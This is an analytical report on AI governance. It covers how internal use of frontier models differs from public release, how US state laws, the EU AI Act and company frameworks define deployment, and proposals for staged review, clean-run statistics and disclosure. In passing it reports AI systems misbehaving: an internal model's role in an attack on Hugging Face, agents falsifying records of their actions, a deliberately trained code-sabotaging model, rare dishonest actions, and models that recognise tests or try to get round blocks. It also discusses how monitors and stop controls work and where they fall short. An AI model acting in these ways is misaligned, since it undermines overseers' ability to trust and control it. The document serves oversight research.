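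Access to Mythos 5.1 also widened without a new model. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply to use advanced cyber abilities with less blocking. It created three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1 and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them. A company that wrote new profiles only when it launched models would have missed this change. A price cut can similarly increase the scale of use. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, so the same budget buys about three times as much text from the newer model.

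Some models affect the public without being released. OpenAI's long-running model was available only inside the company when it disproved the Erdős conjecture, and mathematicians can use that result even though they can't use the model. Such a model has no release date around which to compare risk, and the access line of its profile shows no outsiders. The profile should therefore record which outputs leave the company as well as who can use the model. A disproof is fairly safe to publish because experts can check it line by line. Software written by an unreleased model may reach many more people, most of whom will never read the code.

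Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risks of using it internally. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, which kept a strong hacking tool from millions of people. But the model continued to help with research and training inside the company, so withholding it did little to reduce the risk of sabotage there.

### What a release can still change

A release usually changes the number of potential misusers more than anything else. Even a restricted programme can grow quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations on June 2 to the roughly 50 that had started in April. This roughly quadrupled the number of organisations within two months, but the programme was still tiny compared with a public release.

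A release also brings a wider variety of inputs. Employees of an AI company mostly use a model for code and research, whereas the public will give it tax forms, love letters and documents with hidden instructions. This variety matters when a model misbehaves only in particular circumstances. To test its own methods, Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code only after the model had used the same memory file across several sessions. Anthropic's alignment audit missed this behaviour, and ordinary internal use would not have triggered it, though the company acknowledges that new internal software could. Unfamiliar situations can therefore arise without a release, but a release brings far more of them at once.

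Release generally increases outside scrutiny as well. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model kept inside a company may never receive the outside testing and public attention that come with a product launch. Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic published a long system card for it, the company's first for a model it had not made generally available, and invited outside groups to test it. Fangcun, by contrast, needed no invitation to test DeepSeek's model because it could use a public API.

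Commercial dependence makes a release harder to reverse. When Mythos 5 became unavailable, apparently because of US export controls, Anthropic apologised to customers and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. It later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. The case shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model, but its customers will want it back. The company's own staff can become dependent too. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. The estimate is subjective, but staff who believe it will not welcome a pause in using the model.

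If the company releases downloadable weights, it also loses the ability to withdraw the model. No amount of internal use has this effect unless someone steals or leaks the weights.

A system's affordances and persistence may already be greater inside the company than they will ever be for the public. Delaney and colleagues note that internal systems, and the staff who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the weights themselves. A customer's agent can damage the customer's business, but it normally has no permission to alter the next model. Staff can also let a system run for days on the company's own hardware, while customers pay for each token and may face usage limits.

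Safeguards can also be weaker inside the company that develops a model. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, to measure the worst a model can do. Anthropic used one for its biology tests of Mythos Preview. Accurate tests need these versions because refusals would hide the model's abilities. A malicious employee would also most want to use them, but few people need them, so a company can tightly restrict access.

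### Gradual release as a source of safety knowledge

Companies have a good argument for releasing models gradually. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never exactly match actual use. It proposes giving a model to a limited group, watching closely, pausing when something goes wrong, and turning each failure into a new test before expanding access. If a company instead kept a model in the laboratory until it felt certain, the problems its tests had missed would all appear at once on release.

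The argument is stronger when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest actions by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (single responses by the model). If completions are independent, testers need about 1.5 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions, and more if the true rate is lower. A small group is unlikely to produce that many in a day. Anthropic says its 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later, monitored use. It gives other reasons for missing it too, including the difficulty of simulating very long sessions.

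But OpenAI learned these things from internal use of its long-running model, and Anthropic learned them from internal use of Mythos Preview, so neither case shows that a company has to release a model to learn how it behaves. Outside partners' small-scale use of Mythos Preview produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. That may be because there were few partners, or because they gave the model less freedom or watched it less carefully. Internal use at a company with thousands of working agents can now provide much of the experience that once required customers.

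Internal use is a poor way to learn about misuse, since employees are mostly not trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic planned to launch its new cyber safeguards with a less dangerous model, an upcoming Claude Opus, and refine them before relying on them for models as capable as Mythos. It also based its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in safeguards, on generally available models. Testing safeguards on less dangerous models first seems the best form of gradual release, because the company learns how outsiders attack them while the model can do less harm.

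The greater loss from relying on internal use is that outsiders see only what the company shows them. Anthropic described its incidents in unusual detail, but it did so six weeks after internal use began and chose which details to publish. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover means, motive and opportunity, as METR's assessment did, but details of defences against malicious employees would stay confidential. This would give outsiders some of what a release gives them now, though they would still rely largely on the company's own measurements. A report also can't replace independent use, because outsiders using the model may notice problems that nobody at the company thought to look for.

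### What AI researchers expected in 2025

How much this matters depends on how often companies keep their best models internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked whether companies would release models able to contribute meaningfully to developing frontier AI. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that it would vary by company.

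The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten, researchers mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of the chips. On the other side, researchers in ten interviews argued that companies need revenue and investors, so holding a model back is expensive. In seven, they raised the possibility that governments would intervene to prevent secrecy.

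The study is better evidence of the arguments participants make than of how likely each outcome is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed only those who accepted, some of whom they found through personal contacts or recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and with 20 people, classifying a few answers differently would change the percentages noticeably. The interviews took place months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so the participants were not reacting to that decision. The decision also does little to confirm their forecast, because Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of cyberattacks rather than an advantage in research, and it still gave the model to partners.

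One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Companies would then release a different model from the one doing the most sensitive work. An evaluator who compared the cheaper model's profiles from the day before and the day after its launch would get an accurate answer about that model, but would also need a profile of the large one.

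## Checking what laws and company policies count as deployment

Half of the researchers with a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable models in-house. A safety duty that starts with a release may never apply to such models, depending on how each rule defines deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues reviewed existing law and found that "deploy" can often be read more broadly than public release. Some newer laws define the word more narrowly and cover internal use with other verbs, such as "use" or "operate". It helps to read the definitions first, then check whether other terms cover what "deploy" leaves out.

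For each duty, it helps to identify the event that triggers it, the dimension of the deployment profile that event concerns, and whether a later change triggers it again. Suppose a rule requires a safety report before a company makes a model available to customers. A change in access triggers that duty. If the company later connects the same model to customers' bank accounts, access hasn't changed, so the company may not owe a new report even though the system can now do much more damage.

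### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party" to run, alter, copy or build into other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

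A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how the definition works, assuming its training passed the computing threshold. METR had the model to evaluate it, so giving METR access was not deployment. Giving it to partners who used it to fix their own code probably was deployment, although the public had no access. Giving it to pilot users before the April announcement is harder to classify, because it depends on whether they were mainly evaluating the model or using it.

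Giving third parties access to a model triggers the reporting duty only the first time. A company that expanded access to the same model from fifty partners to fifty million customers would probably not need a new report, because the model would be neither new nor substantially modified. Attaching a shell to the model or starting a thousand more copies doesn't modify it either. The developer explains in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

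SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, and the office must limit who can read it.

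Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on its output. In a deployment profile, those would be changes in persistence, scale or affordances. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview after February 24 would count as extensive on almost any reading, since staff used it broadly, often as an agent. But a company could plausibly say that ten agents are not extensive use, even though ten agents with credentials for its computing cluster could do serious damage in a week.

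The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because it can make the duties on internal use depend on whether a company sells anything. A company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing might have no revenue. Unless an affiliate's revenue brought it above $500 million, it would not be a large frontier developer, and those duties would not apply to it.

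The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on release or revenue. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Most of it covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

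It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify as a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and breaking into another company's systems does not in itself deceive OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, but the cases METR found were small experiments, and lawyers could disagree about whether they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An unreleased model can therefore break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a report.

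### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kwon and Casper find that its definition of "deploy" and its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the undefined word "extensively". New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years.

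New York's law applies to the companies that train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. If a hospital connects a model to its live patient records through an API, the system gains affordances and its mistakes could do much more harm, but the hospital has no duty under this law. The model's developer probably has no new duty either, because it has not changed the model.

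Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act also limits "deploy" to release to third parties. But from January 1, 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. "Operate" would naturally include running a model for the company's own staff, so this duty would apply even to a model that hasn't been released.

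The statement has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. The company must renew it every year, or sooner if that information changes materially or the model changes owner, but would not have to renew it early just because it was running ten times as many copies.

The independent audit is more useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check whether it has complied with the section of the law that covers the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this, but can require them to read the materials on its premises without taking copies.

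This lets someone outside the company check its account of internal use. California's law does not require such a check. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, and a company that sets a high bar for "extensive" use could comply while checking very little. The fines are also small for companies this size. They are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

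### The EU AI Act and purely internal models

The EU AI Act distinguishes between placing an AI system on the market and putting it into service. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, as when a company starts selling a translation program there. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the definition of making available as supplying a system or model for distribution or use "in the course of commercial activity", whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use, either to someone else or for the provider's "own use", as when a company builds a translation program for its own office.

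The dispute arises because the article on the Act's scope mentions both events for AI systems but only placing on the market for general-purpose AI models. The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk" apply to the most capable of these models. A company could therefore argue that a model it only uses itself was never placed on the market, so those duties don't apply to it.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of a memorandum by Matteo Pistillo, calls the question open but finds this argument unpersuasive. It bases its reply on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Almost any useful internal agent is a model inside a system, because it needs tools, credentials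 and other software. On this reading, the Act covers a model once the company that built it gives it a shell and lets staff in Paris use it.

Pistillo also considers whether the Act's exemptions for research could apply. One exemption covers research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but an internal agent already in use is past that stage. Another covers models and systems made and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, partly by comparison with EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. A model built only to study how models misbehave could be exempt, but one that helps to build the company's next commercial model probably could not. He acknowledges that the European Commission might interpret scientific research more broadly.

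The best argument on the other side is in the same recital, which also provides that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Correspondingly, Bird & Bird report that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that *are* essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

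An AI company's exemption would then depend on whether building its next model is essential to providing a product. If agents write most of the code for a model that the company will sell, their work is hard to call inessential. If a few researchers use an agent to try ideas that may never reach a product, the company has a much better case for exemption. Whether the Act applies would depend on how important the work is to the product, rather than on how many people use the model or what it can do.

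The attack on Hugging Face has made the question more urgent. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a Lawfare analysis, Andrš (2026) starts from the role of OpenAI's internal research model in the attack and concludes that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. Her caution seems right. Pistillo's reading fits the text well for agents that help make commercial products, but no court has tested it, and a company that wanted certainty would have to plan for both outcomes.

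### The EU Code of Practice and later changes

Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that once the Act covers a model, the duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. This seems to conflict with Pistillo's view that training alone doesn't bring a model within the Act, but the two are compatible if a company that trains a model and never uses or supplies it has no duties, while one that intends to put a model on the market has to manage the model's risks from the start of training.

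The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, covers more of a deployment profile than the state laws do. Kwon and Casper report that it requires evaluations throughout a model's life, including when the model's affordances or the computing power used to train or run it change. A company must also update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists access to additional tools as an example. A signatory that gives a covered model a shell may therefore have to reassess it, even if the same people are using it.

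The company still decides what is material. It has to act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification no longer holds. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could call each small change immaterial even if the changes together made a system much more capable. For example, an agent might receive one new credential a week and have access to most of the company's systems after six months, even though no single credential seemed important.

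The state laws have the same weakness between their fixed dates. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects new tools throughout February. By March the system may be quite different, but the next summary isn't due until the quarter ends.

### What officials can find out about internal use

Officials also know much less about an internal system than about a public one. Users complain about a released model, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not its developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper argue that enforcement is circular without this outside information, because officials may need facts about a system to show that a law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

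They consider the problem most acute in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from covered developers, but officials would have to know which companies to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal system for years without the government finding out.

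The quarterly summaries give officials in California and New York a starting point, but not the underlying test results. The EU has a similar gap. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators would receive the company's general safety framework for an internal-only model, but would get the detailed report on the model itself only when the company places it on the market. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, companies would also have to submit that report for many internal models.

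Employees can fill some of the gap. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer outside that group who notices an agent using a stranger's password has weaker protection under this law. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports and whistleblowers reveal failures but not how a system normally works, so officials have little to compare a failure with.

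Kwon and Casper's paper dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover Illinois. The auditor there will be able to see material that officials elsewhere receive only in summary. Their finding about verification therefore still holds for California and New York, but will be less true of Illinois from 2028.

### Company policies on internal use

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's SB 53, the EU Code and similar rules. It covers models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the internal cases concern risks from models getting around oversight. SB 53's clause is broader, covering catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with evasion of oversight as one example. The framework's narrower wording doesn't show that OpenAI ignores the other risks, because OpenAI says it has a separate Preparedness Framework, which can go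 further than the law requires.

The document also uses "deployed" in two ways. In the passage on scope, a model can be deployed internally. In a later passage, OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" and may also deploy it, as if internal use weren't deployment. So when OpenAI promises a set of evaluations "before deployment", a reader can't tell from that promise alone whether the evaluations must come before staff start using a model or only before customers do.

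In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the safety reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it had conducted before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Reviewing internal use addresses the threat of sabotage more directly than a rule about customers does, but "large-scale" is about as open to interpretation as "extensively".

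Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview offers a more precise trigger, since the 24-hour review came before an increase in affordances. The date of that increase is easy to establish from the company's records and doesn't depend on anyone's view of what counts as extensive. But what Anthropic did for one model is weaker than a promise to do it for every model, and staff at another company could not rely on it.

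These differences make it unreliable to compare companies by whether each one "tests before deployment". DeepSeek, for instance, runs additional checks before it publishes weights, but a company that only hosts its models may never publish any. An evaluator should find the passage that names the event, then record in the profile the event's date and who received the model.

### Federal incident reporting since October 2026

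The US federal government has moved towards using a different trigger, the incident itself. President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is February 1, 2027.

TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that the task force issued its first instruction on October 10, saying that companies must report cases of runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. TRT Haber presents this as the start of mandatory reporting, but a week later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting. The instruction shows what the administration expects, but it is weak evidence of a legal duty with a definition,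 a deadline and a penalty.

MeriTalk's example of what the administration has in mind is a series of tests between May and August 2026, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. California's definition of a critical safety incident would almost certainly not cover this, since it involved no injury or catastrophe. A federal rule could therefore require reports of much smaller incidents, including those caused by models that nobody outside the company can use.

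In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, says that companies must make sure their products are safe when they release them and must notify the government when problems arise. He also wants officials to be able to verify companies' claims, possibly through outside auditors. If the task force adopts the release and notification requirements, the United States would have one check when a company gives people access to a product and another when the product causes harm, but none when a company gives an internal agent new tools.

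### The rules against the four dimensions

In the table, "yes" means that a change in that dimension can start the duty.

| Duty | What starts it | Access | Affordances | Persistence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency report: California, New York, Illinois** | Supplying a new or substantially modified model to a third party | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Review of internal use: the same states** | A decision to use a model "extensively" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
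| **Summary of internal-use assessments: the same states** | The calendar, usually every three months | No | No | No | No |
| **Incident report: the same states** | Serious harm, or certain deception of the developer | No | No | No | No |
| **Disclosure statement: New York, Illinois** | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | No | No | No | No |
| **Duties for models: EU AI Act** | First supply in the EU; possibly internal use inside a system | Yes | Possibly, when the model becomes part of a system | No | No |
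| **New assessment: EU Code of Practice** | A material change to a covered model or its use | No | Yes | Partly, through inference computing | Partly, through inference computing |
| **Evaluations: OpenAI's framework** | "Deployment", which sometimes includes internal use | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Safety review: Google DeepMind's framework** | An external launch, or large-scale internal use of certain models | Yes | No | No | Yes |

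No rule in the table clearly triggers a duty when a system runs for longer or begins to keep a memory. A company could extend an agent's runs from an hour to a week, and only the Code, or one reading of "extensively", would give it a reason to reassess the agent.

### The case for release as a trigger

Release is still a sensible trigger for many duties because people outside the company can see it. When a company starts selling a model, customers, rivals and journalists usually notice the same day. An official can find the date online and check whether the company has published its report. To prove that a company had begun to use a model "extensively", the official would need the company's internal logs and would have to establish what "extensively" means.

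Under California's SB 53, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them. It must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Release is a good test by both criteria.

Applying a rule at launch also encourages compliance, because a company that wants revenue has a reason to finish its paperwork first. A duty attached to every new tool or longer run would interrupt ordinary research, and staff might learn to fill in the forms without thinking. Kwon and Casper themselves acknowledge that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research.

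A release date can be ambiguous, however. Some partners had Mythos Preview for weeks before its announcement, and a company can choose when to call a preview a release. The law can manage these problems by defining release as the first supply to any third party, as the three states do, and requiring the company to record the date.

Release is a good trigger for rules on misuse by outsiders and on correlated failure. The more serious problem is that it can come months too late, or never, for rules on unauthorised action and sabotage inside an AI company. Rules on those threats need a trigger that the company can date from its own records and an auditor can check afterwards, such as the day a model first receives credentials for the company's systems.

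## Setting safety checks that respond to changes in use

A company can set such triggers without waiting for a law. It needs to identify the changes that could undo its reasons for thinking a system safe, and review each one before it takes effect. Safety cases already imply this. Under a UK AI Safety Institute definition that Anthropic adopted for its own sketches of safety cases, each one is an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so the argument may fail if the environment changes.

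### The review procedure

The company first sets a baseline, which is the deployment profile on the day it accepts the safety argument. Staff should check this profile against the system's actual connections and the number of copies running. They then keep it unchanged to compare with later profiles.

Next, the company lists the changes that require a review and the evidence each one needs. It can choose the evidence using a scheme from Delaney and colleagues, who sort safety arguments by whether the system lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to do harm. A more capable model weakens an argument from means, and a new credential weakens one from opportunity. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first as models improve, and consider arguments from opportunity strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls to test them. The list below is an example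 for an agent.

| Change | Evidence before approval | First stage | Stop and reverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New user group** | Attacks on the safeguards this group will face; a tested way to withdraw access | A few hundred invited users | Somebody finds a reliable way round the safeguards: close the accounts |
| **New credential** | A list of everything it opens, tested from inside the sandbox | Read-only use, or a copy of the data | The agent uses it outside its task: revoke it |
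| **Longer run limit** | Tests as long as the new limit, with blocked routes and compaction | Twice the old limit | The agent tries to get round a block: restore the old limit |
| **Memory switched on** | Attempts to plant false entries and trigger them in later sessions | One team, with no documents from outside | The agent acts on a false entry: restore an earlier memory |
| **Tenfold rise in copies** | Enough runs without a serious event; a list of channels that copies share | Twice the old number | Copies communicate through an unlisted channel: return to the old number |

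For any of these changes, reviewers also need to know how well the monitoring works. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report what share of known bad actions a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. A company can measure the detection rate by training a model to misbehave and checking how often the monitor detects it.

The company then expands use in stages. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three broader stages: sandboxed research, use by employees and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move. These stages are too coarse to be the only triggers for a review, because a company could give an agent already in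 internal use a new credential and a memory, and run a hundred times as many copies of it, without moving it to the next stage.

Finally, before expanding the deployment, the company decides what will make it stop and who can give the order. A model's failed attempts at misaligned action should count as reasons to stop, because whether an attempt succeeds may depend on luck. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that a misalignment incident begins with the intent or the attempt, even if a safeguard prevents the action.

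A stop order also has to work quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central control system at OpenAI. The software running a model must get permission from this system before it generates an answer, and generation ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. If the control system fails, it blocks every request. OpenAI applied this mode first to research on its frontier models. The design is sound, but a copy of a model writing 50 tokens per second could still produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, and a command to delete a folder takes only about a dozen. The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice the problem.

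### How many clean runs a company needs

Adding copies is the change for which test results are easiest to misread. Suppose a company runs an agent *n* times without a serious event. If the chance of a serious event in one run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

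When *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. At 30,000 runs a day, the tests can't rule out 300 serious events a day, though the true number may be zero.

To bound the expected number at *m* events a day when the system does *N* runs a day, the company needs about

*n* = 3*N*/*m*

clean runs. For one event a day at 30,000 runs a day, that is 90,000, or three days' worth of use at full scale.

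| Clean runs | Upper bound per run | Events allowed at 3,000 runs a day | Events allowed at 30,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1% | 30 a day | 300 a day |
| **9,000** | 0.033% | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| **90,000** | 0.0033% | 1 every ten days | 1 a day |
| **33 million** | 0.000009% | 1 every ten years | 1 a year |

One serious event a day would be far too many for most purposes, but showing that the rate is below one a year would take three years' worth of full use without one. Counting clean runs can therefore justify an expansion only when the events are tolerable or other safeguards limit the damage.

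The formula also helps set the length of a stage. At 3,000 runs a day, the company collects 90,000 runs in 30 days. If one serious event occurs in that time, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need about 142,000 runs to bring the bound back to one event a day. If it retrains the agent to fix the fault, it should in principle restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs came from a different system.

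A run can look clean because the monitor missed a serious event. If the monitor catches a share *d* of serious events, the upper bound on their rate after *n* apparently clean runs becomes 3/(*n*·*d*). If it catches half of them, 90,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with up to two serious events a day.

### Tests that differ from real use

All these bounds hold only under test conditions, which differ from actual use. Suppose that in 1% of real runs the agent faces an impossible task and a weak barrier, and that it causes a serious event in 10% of those runs. The overall rate is then 0.1%, or 30 events a day at 30,000 runs a day. If the tests contain only possible tasks, the company could run 90,000 of them, or even nine million, without seeing one event.

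The tests may also be less independent than they look. If 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the behaviour depends entirely on the task, the company effectively has 30 results. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and setting a level at which it blocks further progress. That makes sense, because running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises them all.

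Monitored use at a small scale avoids some of these problems because the tasks are real, but it can't show behaviour that appears only when many agents interact. Three thousand agents may never find a shared channel that 30,000 would find within hours, so the chance of such behaviour per run could rise with the number of copies. Forecasts of rare behaviour, like those of Jones and colleagues, have the same limitation. The company should also test interacting groups of agents and give each stage enough time for slow failures to appear.

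### Reports on internal use

Outsiders can check little of this unless companies report it. Delaney and colleagues propose a decision tree for reporting internal use to regulators. The company first asks whether a system poses more risk than any it has released, perhaps because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the company asks whether the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report. If an increase invalidates the safety case, the company has 14 days to submit a new one, or a shorter update if only part of the case has failed. The company must also submit a new case after a serious unforeseen incident. Otherwise it reports every three months.

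This would catch a much stronger model or a large increase in an agent's privileges. A single new tool would not by itself bring a system into scope, and at most would appear in the next quarterly report. That keeps the burden reasonable, but the 14 days allowed for reporting are a weakness. If a company reports only after making the change, an agent doing 30,000 runs a day could complete 420,000 before the regulator hears of it. The company should therefore complete its own review before making the change.

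The examples in the scope question cover capability, safeguards and training, but not access to sensitive systems, although Delaney and colleagues include expanded access in their definition of internal use. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent built on a public model is out of scope, even if the internal version has credentials for the training cluster.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, handle that case better. They cover any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or the maintenance of core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They want companies to disclose information in four categories:

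- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their effect on training pipelines an expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what safeguards exist, and how the company has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** which uses are prohibited, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

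A company would report after any significant change in use, or after 90 days if that came sooner. It would also report each new privileged use, even if it thought the existing safety case covered the risk. Under these rules, the company would have to report when a coding agent first worked on training data, and probably when the agent's run limit increased from hours to days.

A rise in the number of copies would be easier to miss. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many deployments were active at once and how long each had run, but gave both questions lower priority. This seems a mistake for agents that can interact. The share of computing that internal models use indicates the number of copies only roughly, because it can stay the same while total computing grows tenfold.

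Charnock and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a false claim would leave a written record. A record deters a company only if somebody can later compare it with the facts, and the researchers admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models and infrastructure. Release dates also create pressure to mislead. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack that monitoring of tests was inadequate. Executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

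### Safety cases for training

OpenAI changed its position after the incidents of 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

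The guidelines include several good checks, which Bu (卜) describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every related run when a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. This last rule is important because a safety case can fail without any change to the system.

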